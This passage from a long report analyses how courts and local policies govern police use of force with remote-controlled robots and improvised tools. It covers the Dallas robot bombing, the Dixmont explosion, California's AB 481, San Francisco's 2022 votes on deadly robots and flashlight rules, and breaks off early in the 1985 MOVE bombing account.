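The Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota and six other states, also had to reconsider a case because of *Barnes*. An officer named Bauer had shot a man named Marks with a launcher. The trial court refused Bauer immunity, partly because the two sides disputed what he had intended and partly because it saw no threat serious enough to justify deadly force. The Eighth Circuit agreed in 2024. After the Supreme Court sent the case back, the Eighth Circuit reached the same result, explaining that it had never used the moment-of-threat rule, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026).

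In both cases that were sent back, the same side won again. The Fifth Circuit considered more facts and still found for the officer, while the Eighth Circuit found that it had already considered the additional facts in its case. A department that plans to use a robot should expect a court to examine its planning, but it cannot infer from *Barnes* that the court will be stricter.

### Wanebo's four factors

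Wanebo proposed a stricter test in 2018, seven years before *Barnes*. He would keep the three *Graham* factors (the crime, the threat and the resistance) and add four more for cases in which officers had time to think:

- how much time they had to decide on deadly force;
- whether nonlethal alternatives were available and workable, and whether the officers considered them;
- whether the scene was static or fluid;
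- whether the suspect was an imminent threat, or only in a position to become one.

A court would first consider how much time the officer had. It would apply *Graham* much as courts do now if he could only perceive a threat and react, but would defer to him less if he had longer. Under the static-or-fluid factor, the court would also consider whether the situation kept changing. Officers in a long car chase may have no more chance to plan than officers who face a sudden attack, because the road and the suspect's actions keep changing.

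An available alternative must also be practical, meaning that it could physically work in the situation, and viable, meaning that it would probably lead to a safe arrest. A Taser with a range of about 35 feet is not practical against someone farther away, and tear gas is not viable against a man with a gas mask. Robots add alternatives, since police have used them in standoffs to deliver phones and pizza and to talk with people through a speaker.

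Wanebo uses the Chicago police killing of Laquan McDonald in 2014 to distinguish an actual threat from a possible one. Officers followed the teenager for nearly half a mile as he carried a three-inch folding knife, and called for colleagues with Tasers. He was moving away from the police cars when another officer arrived, stepped toward him and shot him sixteen times. McDonald could have become dangerous, so trying to stop him was reasonable. But in Wanebo's view, he was not threatening anyone when the officer shot him. Prosecutors charged the officer with first-degree murder.

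Some courts already use parts of this test. The Ninth Circuit, for instance, has counted alternative ways of subduing a suspect as an additional factor, while other courts treat alternatives as irrelevant. Wanebo admits that his factors, like any balancing test, leave much to a judge's instincts. But they would require the judge to discuss alternatives and explain the result.

### Dallas and two variants

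Wanebo at first felt that the Dallas bombing was a summary execution in revenge for the deaths of five officers. After working through the factors, he concluded that it was constitutional.

Wanebo gives the police less deference than he would give the officer who wounded Johnson in the street, because they had more than four hours. The scene was mostly static, with Johnson behind his corner and tactical officers at both ends of the hallway. Wanebo finds that the nonlethal weapons would not have worked. A Taser needs a line of sight, and Johnson wore body armor. Johnson would have seen a robot bringing a stun grenade and could have thrown the grenade back. A robot could have delivered tear gas, but the gas might have provoked the charge that Chief Brown feared and hidden Johnson as he charged.

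On the last factor, Wanebo relies almost entirely on the bombs that Johnson said he had planted. He writes that if the danger had been confined to the hallway, this factor might have suggested that the killing was unreasonable, because the officers had good cover and Johnson had not hit any of them during the standoff. But a man with military training who wanted to kill as many people as possible might set off a bomb by cell phone at any moment. There turned out to be no bombs, but that does not matter under *Graham* if the police reasonably believed Johnson.

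Wanebo calls the decision reckless because of the same claim. If the bombs had timers or tripwires, only Johnson could tell police where they were. And if he carried explosives, the police bomb might have set them off. Wanebo still considers the decision reasonable because he thinks every alternative looked worse.

Changing one fact at a time shows which facts this conclusion depends on. In the first variant, Johnson stops shooting two hours before the explosion and does not fire at the robot. In the second, he keeps shooting but never mentions bombs.

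| Factor | Dallas as it happened | Johnson stops shooting | Johnson never mentions bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Hours | Hours | Hours |
| Workable alternatives | None, in Wanebo's view | Waiting, or sending the robot to look | Waiting, though he might still charge |
| Scene | Mostly static | More static | Mostly static |
| Threat | Actual, because of the bomb claim | Doubtful | Probably only possible |
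| Likely result under Wanebo's test | Reasonable but reckless | Hard to defend unless police looked first | Probably unreasonable |

The first variant may be close to what happened. Wanebo could not tell from news accounts whether the last exchange of fire in the hallway came moments before the bomb or almost an hour and a half earlier. Johnson shot at the robot as it approached, but shots at a robot endanger a person only if someone is in the line of fire. The law can also treat them differently from shots at a person. Calo told Roberts about a suspect who fired a shotgun at a police robot and was charged with resisting arrest, not assault.

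A gunman can still be dangerous during a lull. Under *Plumhoff*, police may consider what he did before it, and Wanebo cites a decision in which a threat made days earlier still counted in the officers' favor. Johnson's bomb claim would also still count. But he was bleeding, and after two hours of silence he might have been unconscious. Officers could have sent the robot around the corner with a camera before sending it with a bomb. If they skipped that step, they would have trouble showing that they had to kill him when they did.

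In the second variant, Wanebo's test and current law would probably give different results. A court applying *Graham* alone would very likely uphold the bombing, because Johnson had murdered five officers and was still firing at others. In a 1992 case about a gunman who shot two officers, a federal appeals court needed only four sentences to find deadly force justified. Under Wanebo's test, the cover that protected the officers would count against killing Johnson. But the bombing would also be less reckless without the bomb claim, because police would have no hidden bombs to ask him about and no known risk of a second explosion.

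Wanebo's analysis is weakest on whether police should have waited. He accepts that they could have, but rejects waiting because Johnson might have charged or set off a bomb. Yet to charge the officers in the stairwell, Johnson would have had to cross thirty feet of open hallway toward armed police behind cover. Wanebo himself describes a standoff three months later in Palm Springs, California, where a man who had shot three officers, killing two, barricaded himself at home and exchanged fire with a tactical team. Police took him alive after twelve hours. The main difference between the two standoffs is Johnson's bomb claim, so the case for killing him when police did depends heavily on how seriously they took that claim.

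Extra time can also work against the suspect. When officers have hours to decide, Wanebo expects them to consider both gentler methods and less obvious dangers, such as a phone that sets off a bomb. A department could cite such dangers to justify force that an officer acting on instinct would never have considered. Wanebo's test also covers whether officers thought through the alternatives. He says it is unclear whether the Dallas police did, but he does not fault them because he finds that none of the alternatives he examines would have worked. This part of the test can matter only if officers record their reasons before they act.

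### An explosive against an occupied house in Dixmont

Two years after Dallas, police in Maine used a robot to set off an explosive at a house with a man inside. On June 28, 2018, officers went to Michael Grendell's home in Dixmont after a neighbor reported that Grendell had shot at him the day before. Grendell says he was having a mental health crisis, according to the Sun Journal.

The standoff lasted 20 hours, and negotiations failed. On the morning of June 29, the police detonated the explosive. According to Q106.5's *Dedham man shot by cops after they blew up his house*, officials said they meant to bring down one wall, but the blast brought down the roof and destroyed the house. Bangor Daily News' *The aftermath of Maine police exploding a man's house* (2018) reports that a small dog, a kitten and then Grendell came out of the dust. Officers shot him in the face and torso, and he survived.

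Accounts differ on whether Grendell had a gun when he came out. Q106.5 reports that he came out with one and refused to drop it. Bangor Daily News' *Police blew up his house and shot him* (2019) reports that he allegedly picked one up after coming out. According to the Bangor Daily News (2022), the head of the state police said that the explosive had drawn Grendell out and that he kept walking toward officers with a firearm. Grendell later pleaded no contest to reckless conduct and criminal threatening, both with a dangerous weapon.

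Police used force twice that morning, and a court could judge the two uses differently. Under the moment-of-threat rule, the shooting would be easy to justify if the man was walking toward the officers with a gun. Under *Barnes*, a court would also consider the 20 hours and the explosion. The case also raises the question the justices left open, because the police had destroyed the house around an armed man in a crisis and so brought about the confrontation in which they shot him.

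The explosion needs its own justification. By the reasoning in *Terebesi*, the stun-grenade case, setting off an explosive against an occupied home is force even if police aim it at a wall. On Wanebo's factors, the police had plenty of time. Grendell claimed in his lawsuit that they had not waited for a negotiator trained in mental health crises, according to WGAN's *Man who caused police standoff sues officials*. If so, they passed over an alternative that was much more promising with him than with Johnson. How much of a threat he posed depends on what he was doing in the last hours, and the shot his neighbor reported was by then more than a day old. Wanebo's test covers only deadly force, but a charge that can bring down a roof carries a substantial risk of death for anyone under it, even if police say they meant only to open a wall. The mistake also supports Hamilton's concern with the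 amount of force, since an explosive can do far more than its users intend.

No court ruled on any of this. Grendell sued 18 members of the state police and one member of the attorney general's office in federal court in September 2019. He also claimed that the police had no proper warrant for a bomb, and asked for an order to stop them from bombing or shooting anyone again. The case settled in November 2020 for $400,000, which the Sun Journal describes as the most the law allows in a suit against government entities. A settlement creates no precedent, and the amount shows little about how strong the claims were.

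Rulings on force delivered by robot remain rare, and no court has decided whether the Dallas bombing was reasonable. The lack of precedent helps officers who claim qualified immunity. The next person injured by a police robot will have even less to cite than the protester in the March 2026 wristlock case. That protester had a precedent written by Justice Sotomayor when she was an appeals judge, according to *Orders from Monday* (2026), a post on a civil rights law blog.

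## Writing the list of approved tools and uses

The most specific limits on police robots usually come from written policies rather than court rulings. A policy can specify a tool, its authorized uses and who must approve them. California requires local police to write such a policy for many kinds of equipment, and elected officials must vote on it. In 2022, San Francisco's supervisors used that procedure to decide whether police could kill with a robot, and reversed their decision within a week.

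### California's AB 481

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 481, or AB 481, on September 30, 2021. It is now sections 7070 to 7075 of the state's Government Code, and it requires local law enforcement agencies to get approval for their "military equipment." The name is misleading. The California Department of Justice's *Guidance for Preparing Assembly Bill 481 "Military Equipment" Use Policies* (2024) explains that an item can count even if it did not come from the military and soldiers use nothing like it. The law lists fifteen categories, which include:

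- remotely piloted vehicles that fly or drive, whether or not they carry a weapon;
- armored vehicles, and weaponized vehicles of any kind;
- explosive breaching tools, stun grenades and tear gas;
- long-range acoustic devices, the loudspeakers in *Edrei*;
- launchers for beanbags, rubber bullets and similar projectiles;
- other equipment that the local governing body thinks needs more oversight.

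The law leaves out standard service weapons, handheld pepper spray and general equipment that the federal Defense Logistics Agency does not control. It therefore does not cover flashlights or ordinary patrol cars, like the one in *Scott v. Harris*, no matter how officers use them.

Police have a reason to want unarmed robots left out too, since a camera on wheels requires the same paperwork as an armored truck. As introduced, the California Legislature's *CA AB2014*, a bill from the 2023–2024 session, would have covered remote vehicles only if they were weaponized. A different bill changed the definition in September 2024, according to the Los Angeles Police Department's *Assembly Bill 481* page, but the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *AB 481* page still lists remote vehicles without requiring a weapon. The weapon requirement matters for repurposed tools because a law limited to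 weaponized robots would not have required anyone to write a rule beforehand for the Dallas robot, which was unarmed until the night police put a bomb on it.

Approval and review follow a yearly cycle:

1. The agency drafts a use policy and posts it online at least 30 days before any public hearing on the equipment.
2. The governing body considers the draft at a regular open meeting and hears public comment. This is the elected body that oversees the agency, or an appointed one if no elected body does so directly. For a sheriff, it is the county board of supervisors.
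3. To approve the policy, the governing body passes an ordinance. It must first find that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe, that the policy will safeguard the public's welfare and rights, that any purchase is reasonably cost-effective, and that past use followed the rules or the agency has corrected the problem.
4. Within a year, and every year after that, the agency publishes a report on each type of equipment. It holds a community meeting within 30 days.
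5. The governing body reviews the ordinance at least once a year and votes on whether to renew it. If a type of equipment has not met the standards, the governing body must either withdraw approval for it or change the policy to fix the problem.

The use policy has to describe each model, its capabilities, the number the agency wants, its expected lifespan and its cost. It also has to state the purposes and authorized uses, the legal rules for each use, and the training required before officers use the equipment. It must specify who oversees compliance, what penalties apply (if any), and how the public can complain.

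The requirement to list capabilities next to authorized uses is useful because it lets a reader compare what a device can do with what police may do with it. But the state's sample form lets an agency describe capabilities by citing the manufacturer's product description, which covers the uses the manufacturer had in mind. San Francisco's entry for one heavy robot lists its ability to climb stairs and to lift over 85 pounds with its arm. A supervisor would have to infer from this that the robot could carry a bomb up to someone's door.

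AB 481 does not forbid any particular use, including killing someone with a robot, as long as the governing body approves the policy and can make the required findings. Its main protection against improvisation is that an agency needs new approval before it uses equipment "for a purpose, in a manner, or by a person not previously approved." An agency therefore may not use equipment in a way the policy does not list until the governing body approves it. This default protects people more when the policy describes the listed uses narrowly.

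San Francisco's review for 2025 shows how the yearly process works. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says officers used small throwable robots seven times, to locate suspects in high-risk operations and searches, and used the other ground robots only in training. It lists no injuries, complaints or violations, 17 robots, and $1,445 a year for maintenance. The department posted the report on January 22, 2026, and held public meetings on February 9 and 18. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Resolution No. 390-26* (2026) approved the report and authorized continued use by a vote of 11–0 on June 30.

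The report covers the seven robot uses in a single sentence, which is enough to meet the law's requirement for a summary. A supervisor could not tell from it whether a robot had blocked a doorway or touched anyone. The review also depends on the police filing the report. In May 2024, Supervisor Dean Preston announced that the department had failed to do so, in apparent violation of AB 481 (48 Hills, *SF cops haven't disclosed the latest in military gear*, 2024).

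### San Francisco's vote on deadly robots

The San Francisco police got their ground robots for bomb calls, hazardous materials and scenes that officers could not safely approach. AB 481 required the department to write down what else it might do with them. In the *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), the department acknowledged that its policies had never addressed using force with robots.

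The draft had two sentences on authorized use. One limited the robots to training, criminal apprehensions, critical incidents, exigent circumstances (emergencies), warrant executions and suspicious device checks. The other allowed robots as a deadly force option when the risk of death to the public or officers was imminent and "outweighs any other force option available to SFPD." The quoted wording is muddled because a risk cannot outweigh a force option. The drafters presumably meant the robot had to be better than the alternatives, but they did not say whether officers had to try any of them.

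The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2022), a digital rights group, opposed the draft, warning that police could bring armed robots to every arrest and every search with a warrant, and perhaps to protests, depending on how they defined "critical" and "exigent." The department's definition of critical incidents does include "potentially violent demonstrations," along with earthquakes, plane crashes and large fires.

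The department said lethal use would have meant sending a robot with an explosive charge to breach a structure with a violent or armed person inside. The charge would incapacitate or disorient the person and might kill them. The department said it had no plans to put guns on robots. Chief William Scott called the robot a last resort and said police needed the option in case of mass violence.

The supervisors voted on the policy several times, and news reports disagree about the result of the reversal. Newser (2022), citing the Associated Press, reported a unanimous vote to ban deadly robots. The full sequence of votes is in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2022) for November 29, its minutes for December 6, and the vote history attached to its *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022).

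| Date | Motion | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| November 29 | Supervisor Hillary Ronen's changes to the policy | Failed, 5–6 |
| November 29 | Officers must first try or evaluate alternatives | Passed, 9–2 |
| November 29 | Only three senior officials may authorize deadly use | Passed, 11–0 |
| November 29 | First reading of the policy, with both limits | Passed, 8–3 |
| December 6 | Delete both limits | Passed, 6–5, then rescinded, 11–0 |
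| December 6 | Replace the limits with a ban on deadly use | Passed, 8–3 |
| December 6 | First reading of the policy, with the ban | Passed, 11–0 |
| December 13 | Final passage | Passed, 10–1 |

The supervisors adopted the ban 8–3, then immediately and unanimously approved the whole equipment policy with the ban included. The November 29 version never took effect because it had passed only the first of two required votes.

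The two limits of November 29 were tighter than the draft but still left police considerable discretion. The first required officers either to have tried other force or de-escalation without subduing the threat, or to have evaluated those options and concluded that they would not subdue it. They could therefore meet it without trying anything else. The second required approval from the chief, the assistant chief of operations or the deputy chief of special operations. The Dallas bombing would have met the second limit, because Chief Brown approved it. Whether it would have met the first depends on whether the Dallas police had thought through the alternatives, which Wanebo found unclear.

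Five supervisors who had voted for the policy on November 29 voted for the ban a week later. Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022) reports that one of them, Gordon Mar, said he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities. Activists had pressed supervisors to change their votes, and some supervisors had joined protesters.

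Removing the limits on a use does not forbid it if the underlying permission remains. Supervisor Aaron Peskin's motion, the first attempt at a reversal, struck the two limits without replacing them. Because those limits were amendments to the department's draft, the ordinance would then have approved the draft as written, including its looser sentence on deadly force. The supervisors passed the motion 6–5, rescinded it unanimously, and then voted on a version with an explicit ban.

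The supervisors also sent a copy of the ordinance, limited to ground robots, back to a committee. This let them approve the rest of the equipment while leaving the robot question open.

### What San Francisco's policy says now

The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy*, in effect since January 22, 2023, keeps the draft's list of occasions for using robots and adds the sentence "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." Only trained operators may use the robots, and they must log every deployment. If an officer breaks the policy, the chief can suspend them for up to ten days, and the city's Police Commission can impose harsher discipline.

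The ban has a gap because the classification of a robot's breaching charge depends partly on the outcome. In its November 2022 statement, the department classed the charge as an intermediate force option, or as the next level up if it caused serious injury or death. An officer who planned only to stun a man by blowing in a wall could argue that he was not using the robot as a deadly force option. The argument is weak, because the department acknowledged in the same statement that the charge could be lethal, and police in Dixmont brought down a whole house when they meant to open one wall. But the policy would be clearer if it banned any use with a substantial risk of death or serious injury, whatever the officer intended.

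The charge's place in the policy adds to the problem. Explosive breaching tools have their own entry, which allows their use against barricaded suspects and active shooters. The same entry includes a "pan disrupter," a bomb-disposal device that attaches to a robot. The ban on deadly force is in the robot entry, so an officer who read only the breaching entry would find the department's general force rules cited, but not the ban.

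The robot entry lists the situations in which police may use a robot but specifies little about what the robot may do. For example, "criminal apprehensions" covers looking around a corner, delivering a phone and knocking someone over. The policy limits police to the uses it lists, as AB 481 requires, but the list is so broad that few uses of a robot would fall outside it.

The loudspeaker entry, which covers the Model 100X, the device in *Edrei*, is much more specific. Police may use it only as a public address system, for disasters, rescues, dispersal orders and communicating with suspects in critical incidents. An officer of the Tactical Unit must authorize it, and nobody may use it within 50 feet of people. By the spreading formula used earlier, the level at 50 feet and full volume would be about 112 decibels, which is below the threshold of pain but could still damage hearing. The entry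 rules out what happened in New York, but adding a volume limit would protect people better.

The ban also covers only ground robots. San Francisco's drones have a separate policy. According to *EFF to San Francisco Police* (Lipton and Hussain, 2026), the department's practice now goes beyond that policy. The department has proposed a new drone policy.

### Oakland's disrupter and New Orleans's drones

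Oakland police had made a similar proposal a month before San Francisco's vote, asking to load a robot's disrupter with shotgun rounds. San Francisco's policy describes a pan disrupter as a steel tube filled with water, plugged at one end and capped with a shotgun shell at the other. A bomb technician fires it from a distance to break open a suspicious package. Loaded with live rounds instead of water, the tube works as a gun. Oakland dropped the plan within a week after a public outcry, EFF reported.

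Oakland's proposal shows why it is hard to define when a robot becomes armed. The robot's disrupter already had a barrel and a firing mechanism, so police would have needed only different ammunition. A rule against "arming" robots would have to specify whether a disrupter already counts as a weapon or becomes one when someone changes the ammunition.

404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones* traces two changes to the wording of the city's police drone manual within a few weeks in 2026. Under the manual of February 7, 2024, drones "shall not be equipped with weapons of any kind." On April 16, 2026, a city councilman asked whether any drones in the French Quarter were armed, and a police captain said no. A revised manual dated June 21 allowed weapons with the police superintendent's written approval. On June 24, the council voted 4–3 to spend $250,000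 expanding the French Quarter drone program, after police had told it that the drones would not be armed.

Eye on Surveillance, an activist group in Louisiana, noticed the new language and began calling council members. The June manual disappeared from the department's website on June 30. Its replacement, dated July 1, again bans weapons and adds a ban on "hazardous materials of any kind."

The police said that they "are not and will not be equipping drones with weapons" and that the versions before July 1 were drafts presented for review. They did not answer questions about how or why a draft had appeared on the public website. Their explanation may well be true, since departments do circulate drafts, but someone had still written a provision for armed drones while the council was deciding whether to pay for more drones. Federal aviation rules also prohibit drones that carry a "dangerous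 weapon," so the superintendent's signature alone would not have made an armed flight legal.

Changing San Francisco's ban takes a public vote. The New Orleans council voted on the money for drones, but the police wrote the manual and could change it themselves. People noticed the June version only because an outside group read the website, and they might not notice the next one.

### Which wording stops a camera robot from hitting someone

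Suppose police searching a warehouse for a burglary suspect send in a heavy wheeled robot with a camera and no weapon. It finds the man, who runs for the door, and the operator drives the robot into his legs to stop him. Under *Torres*, the police have seized him by force. Whether their own rules allowed it depends on wording chosen months or years earlier.

A policy can list the occasions when police may use a robot or the actions the robot may perform. San Francisco's policy lists occasions, and it would allow the collision because the police were apprehending a suspect. If it instead listed only actions such as carrying a camera to search a building, driving the robot into someone would be a new use, and AB 481 would require police to get the supervisors' approval first. But nobody can list every harmless use in advance, so police who followed such a list strictly could not use the robot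 to push open a door or bring water to a trapped person unless the policy said so.

Another approach is to list what is banned and allow the rest, but such a list can leave out a lot. San Francisco's ban on deadly force would cover the collision only if the robot was likely to kill or seriously injure the man. A 2015 North Dakota law bans lethal weapons on police drones. Legislators had narrowed the bill, which would also have banned less-lethal weapons, so police could conclude that a drone with a Taser was allowed.

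A ban on arming a device is simple to check, because an inspector can see whether it has a weapon. Illinois banned both lethal and less-lethal weapons on police drones in 2023. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed a bill against weaponized robots in 2024, leaving cities and counties to decide for themselves under AB 481. But even a complete ban on weapons would not cover the warehouse collision, because the robot hurts the man with its weight. Such a ban has the same flaw as a rule that classifies a tool by its name, which the Second Circuit rejected for loudspeakers in *Edrei*.

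Other proposals combine a weapons ban with a rule about effects. A 2021 New York City bill would have barred police from using armed robots, and from using any robot in a way "substantially likely" to cause death or serious injury, according to Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021). The rule about effects would cover a robot pushing someone off a roof, but probably not one knocking a man down on a warehouse floor. A Massachusetts bill addressed control as well as injury, and would have barred police from using robots to threaten or physically restrain people, according to Gizmodo's *Massachusetts Wants to Ban Gun-Wielding Robots*.

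The most detailed model is *Police Robots*, a framework for ground robots and drones from the Policing Project, a center at New York University's law school. It would prohibit police from mounting a weapon on a robot for use against a person, using a robot in a way "reasonably likely to cause death or injury," or using one to threaten someone physically. Under a separate rule, a robot should not intentionally touch a person without consent, push an object into them, or obstruct their movement. That rule has exceptions for protecting the person during a search and rescue and for keeping people away from a hazard.

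That second rule settles the warehouse case whether or not anyone expected an injury. Without it, police could argue about the robot's weight and speed. The rule also settles cases the courts have left uncertain, such as a robot parked in a doorway to keep a man in a room. The ban on threats would have covered the shotgun-armed robot that the FBI sent to the cabin at Ruby Ridge, even though it never fired.

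EFF asked for something similar in June 2026. Guariglia (2026), in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, considers San Francisco's ban too narrow. EFF wants rules that bar both drones and robots from causing any bodily harm, including by "kinetic strikes," pepper spray, rubber bullets and Tasers. It also wants cities and states not to buy armed models. One of its concerns is that whether police drones carry weapons now depends more on manufacturers' promises than on law. The mention of kinetic strikes is important because someone enforcing a ban on armed drones might not consider a drone built to ram people a weapon. A company planned to test such drones, which could crash into a gunman, in Georgia and Florida schools that fall.

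| Wording | Example | Would it stop the warehouse collision? |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted occasions | San Francisco's robot entry | No; this is a criminal apprehension |
| List of permitted actions | A robot may carry a camera to search a building | Yes, until the governing body approves the new use |
| Ban on deadly force | San Francisco's 2022 amendment | No, unless death or serious injury is a substantial risk |
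| Ban on arming the device | New Orleans's drone manual, if it covered ground robots | No; the robot has no weapon |
| Ban on uses likely to kill or seriously injure | The 2021 New York City bill | Probably not |
| Ban on uses likely to injure | The Policing Project's first rule | Probably, if the robot is heavy or fast |
| Ban on bodily harm, including kinetic strikes | EFF's 2026 demands | Yes |
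| Ban on intentional contact | The Policing Project's second rule | Yes |

A "no" in the table means only that this rule does not forbid the collision. Police would still have to meet the reasonableness standard and follow their department's general rules on force.

The strictest wordings can prohibit uses that protect officers. Police in a standoff can use a robot to deliver tear gas and keep officers away from a gunman. The Policing Project's rule would prohibit this if the gas was reasonably likely to injure someone. The group acknowledges the argument that robots with less-lethal weapons could save lives, because officers at a safe distance might not need to shoot. But it also cites concerns that police may use force more readily against someone they see on a screen, and that the robots could misfire or be hacked.

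The group calls its ban a moratorium, or pause. It thinks robotic force isn't safe now because police face too little oversight and liability, and it wants more research on how such robots affect people. One option it suggests is a task force that includes members of affected communities. The task force would study the products on the market, propose safeguards and consider removing immunity from liability for reckless or negligent use. The group also argues that supporters of armed robots should want rules, because a badly handled incident could turn the public against all police robots, including those for search and rescue.

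Nobody has good evidence yet on whether armed robots would lead police to use more force or less. That uncertainty is a reason for a strict default, because a governing body can loosen a rule after studying it but cannot undo an injury. A list of permitted actions, backed by a ban on injury and intentional contact, would clearly allow police to use robots to search, talk to people and carry things, and would require them to ask before trying anything else.

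Such a rule would still block some uses that most people would want. In the variant of the Dallas case where Johnson stops shooting and falls silent, police might want the robot to nudge him to check whether he is conscious before they decide whether to use more force. The Policing Project's contact rule would forbid that unless one of its exceptions applied. A city that wants to allow it could add an exception for checking whether an armed suspect is still responsive, and specify how hard the robot may push.

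## Handling improvised tools in an emergency

A department's list of approved tools and uses cannot cover every situation officers will meet, so many force policies include a clause that lets officers improvise. The clause comes from a model policy by Lexipol, a company that writes policy manuals for police agencies. According to Lexipol's *Police Use of Force*, the model is a starting point for agencies to customize, and each agency remains responsible for what it adopts.

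### What the clause allows

The version in the Austin Police Department's *Response to Resistance* has the heading "Improvising Permitted." The same policy concedes that no order can realistically predict every situation an officer might face. An Austin officer may use an "improvised device or method" on these conditions:

- the officer reasonably believes that the department's standard tools, weapons and methods would be impracticable or ineffective;
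- the improvised use is objectively reasonable, which is the test from *Graham*;
- the officer goes only as far as reasonably appears necessary for a legitimate police purpose.

Only the condition about standard tools is specific to improvising, since the other two apply to force of any kind. Even that condition is loose, because the clause adds that officers may find it "more effective or practicable to improvise." An officer could argue that this allows an improvised tool whenever it would work better than a standard one, even if the standard one would do. The clause mentions "rapidly unfolding conditions" but sets no time limit, requires no supervisor's approval, and does not cap the harm the tool may do. An officer could cite it to justify swinging a flashlight, and a police chief could cite it to justify putting a bomb on a robot, as in Dallas. However, it cannot override a statute such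 as AB 481.

Other departments have narrowed the clause. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Improvised Weapons or Techniques* (2024) limits it to "rare and emergent circumstances" and requires the force to be proportional as well as reasonable.

### Rules for flashlights and patrol cars

Departments have more exact rules for flashlights and patrol cars, the improvised weapons they know best. Under the Seattle Police Department's *Use of Force Tools* (2023), an officer may hit someone with a flashlight only if the officer needs to strike immediately and no other less-lethal option, such as a Taser, baton or pepper spray, is feasible. The officer must then justify each strike in a report.

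Seattle's policy also addresses officers who create their own emergencies by leaving their baton behind, since they often then have only a flashlight to strike with. Not carrying a baton does not justify regular use of a flashlight, and the policy prohibits "routine reliance" on improvised weapons. The Seattle Police Department (2015) already had this rule for flashlights, and the current version also covers other objects.

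Miami went further and prohibited "the calculated use of a flashlight as a weapon," with no exception for emergencies. The word "calculated" may still allow an officer to strike on reflex. The Stanford Center for Racial Justice's *Batons And Other Impact Weapons* (2022), a model policy, rejects Miami's approach because an officer who may not use a flashlight might use a gun instead. Like most of the policies the center reviewed, its model bans improvised impact weapons except in emergencies. It also usefully requires the officer to switch back to an approved option as soon as possible.

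Rules for patrol cars have to separate trained maneuvers from improvised ones. In Seattle, parking in front of a stationary car without touching it counts as minimal force. Officers may pin a car in place only if they have practiced doing so with an instructor. They may ram a car only in an emergency, when all other reasonable means of stopping it have failed and the driver poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury. When feasible, they should first make a plan and try to get a supervisor's approval. Under Seattle's ramming rule, the deputy in *Scott v. Harris* would have had to explain why he rammed Harris's car without first trying the maneuver he had permission to use.

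Driving at a person on foot is more dangerous still. The San Diego County Sheriff's training bulletin *Vehicle as a Deadly Weapon* (2017) tells deputies to use a patrol car as a weapon only against an imminent threat of death or great bodily injury, and notes that the department does not train them to do it. In its example, a man who has attacked several people walks toward a crowd with a raised baseball bat. The bulletin suggests the deputy stop at a safe distance and give orders over the car's loudspeaker, then move to the usual force options if the man resists.

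| Policy | When an officer may improvise | Added conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Austin, any device | Standard tools seem impracticable or ineffective | None in the clause |
| Los Angeles County Sheriff, any device | The same, in "rare and emergent circumstances" | Force must be proportional |
| Seattle, flashlights and similar objects | Immediate need to strike and no feasible less-lethal option | Justify each strike; no routine reliance |
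| Seattle, ramming a car | Other reasonable means have failed and the threat is grave | Plan and seek approval when feasible |
| San Diego County Sheriff, patrol car as a weapon | Imminent threat of death or great bodily injury | Follow the deadly force rules |
| Stanford model, impact weapons | Approved options are used up, unavailable or likely to fail | Switch back as soon as possible; a supervisor reviews every strike |
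| Miami, flashlights | Never, if the use is "calculated" | None |

### How Los Angeles changed the flashlight

On June 23, 2004, police in Los Angeles chased Stanley Miller, a suspected car thief. He stopped his car, ran beside a concrete flood channel and then raised his hands. One officer tackled him and another tried to handcuff him. A third, John Hatfield, hit him 11 times with a flashlight while two television helicopters filmed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bratton Vows to Review Police Use of Flashlights*.

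Los Angeles police chief William Bratton said that department policy allowed "distraction blows" with flashlights against combative suspects. But the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD Manual Doesn't Bar Flashlight as Weapon* reports that the manual did not specifically mention using flashlights to subdue people, and that the department did not train officers to do it. New York, Chicago and Detroit had already severely restricted the practice. The NZ Herald cites more than 50 reported incidents in Los Angeles since 2002.

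The city changed both the flashlight and the rule for using it. The LAPD's *Los Angeles Police Commission Approves Flashlight Policy* sets out the rule that a flashlight is mainly for illumination. Officers may strike with it only in an emergency when a baton is not feasible. They must report why they used it instead of another impact weapon, and the department will "critically" review the reason.

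Bratton also banned the large metal flashlights, which were about two feet long and weighed two pounds. In November 2005 the department asked manufacturers for one that was too small and light to be a dangerous weapon but still bright and durable, according to American City & County's *L.A. Police Turn to a Lighter Flashlight*. The department chose a model made by Pelican, a local company. It was ten inches long and weighed less than twelve ounces, according to LAist.

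The old flashlight carries about fifteen times as much energy as the new one when an officer swings it from the wrist, and about four times as much when he swings it from the shoulder with a straight arm two feet long. This rough calculation assumes that each flashlight's weight is spread evenly along its length and that he swings both at the same rate.

The smaller flashlight limits the harm even when an officer ignores the rule or has no time to think about it. Los Angeles could make this change because a flashlight does not need to be heavy to be bright. The same approach would not work for a bomb-disposal robot, which needs a strong arm to do its job. The Stanford center's objection to Miami's ban applies here too, since an officer with a lighter flashlight has one fewer alternative to a gun. But Los Angeles officers also had batons, which the department did train them to use.

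### The bombing of the MOVE house

The worst American example of an improvised police weapon predates all of these rules. In 1978, a Philadelphia police officer died in a gunfight when the city tried to evict members of MOVE, a Black liberation group, from a house. In the early 1980s, MOVE members moved into a row house on Osage Avenue in West Philadelphia, where they threatened neighbors and police over loudspeakers and built a bunker on the roof. *In re City of Philadelphia Litigation* (1995), a ruling by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, describes in detail what happened when police came to arrest four people on May 13, 1985.

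The police had evacuated the neighborhood the day before. At about 5:30 a.m., Police Commissioner Gregore Sambor gave the people in the house 15 minutes to surrender. When they refused, officers tried to blast small holes in the side walls and pump in tear gas. Someone inside opened fire, and a gun battle lasted at least an hour and a half. The officers could not get the gas through the fortified walls and gave up. As they retreated, they heard children's voices in the basement.

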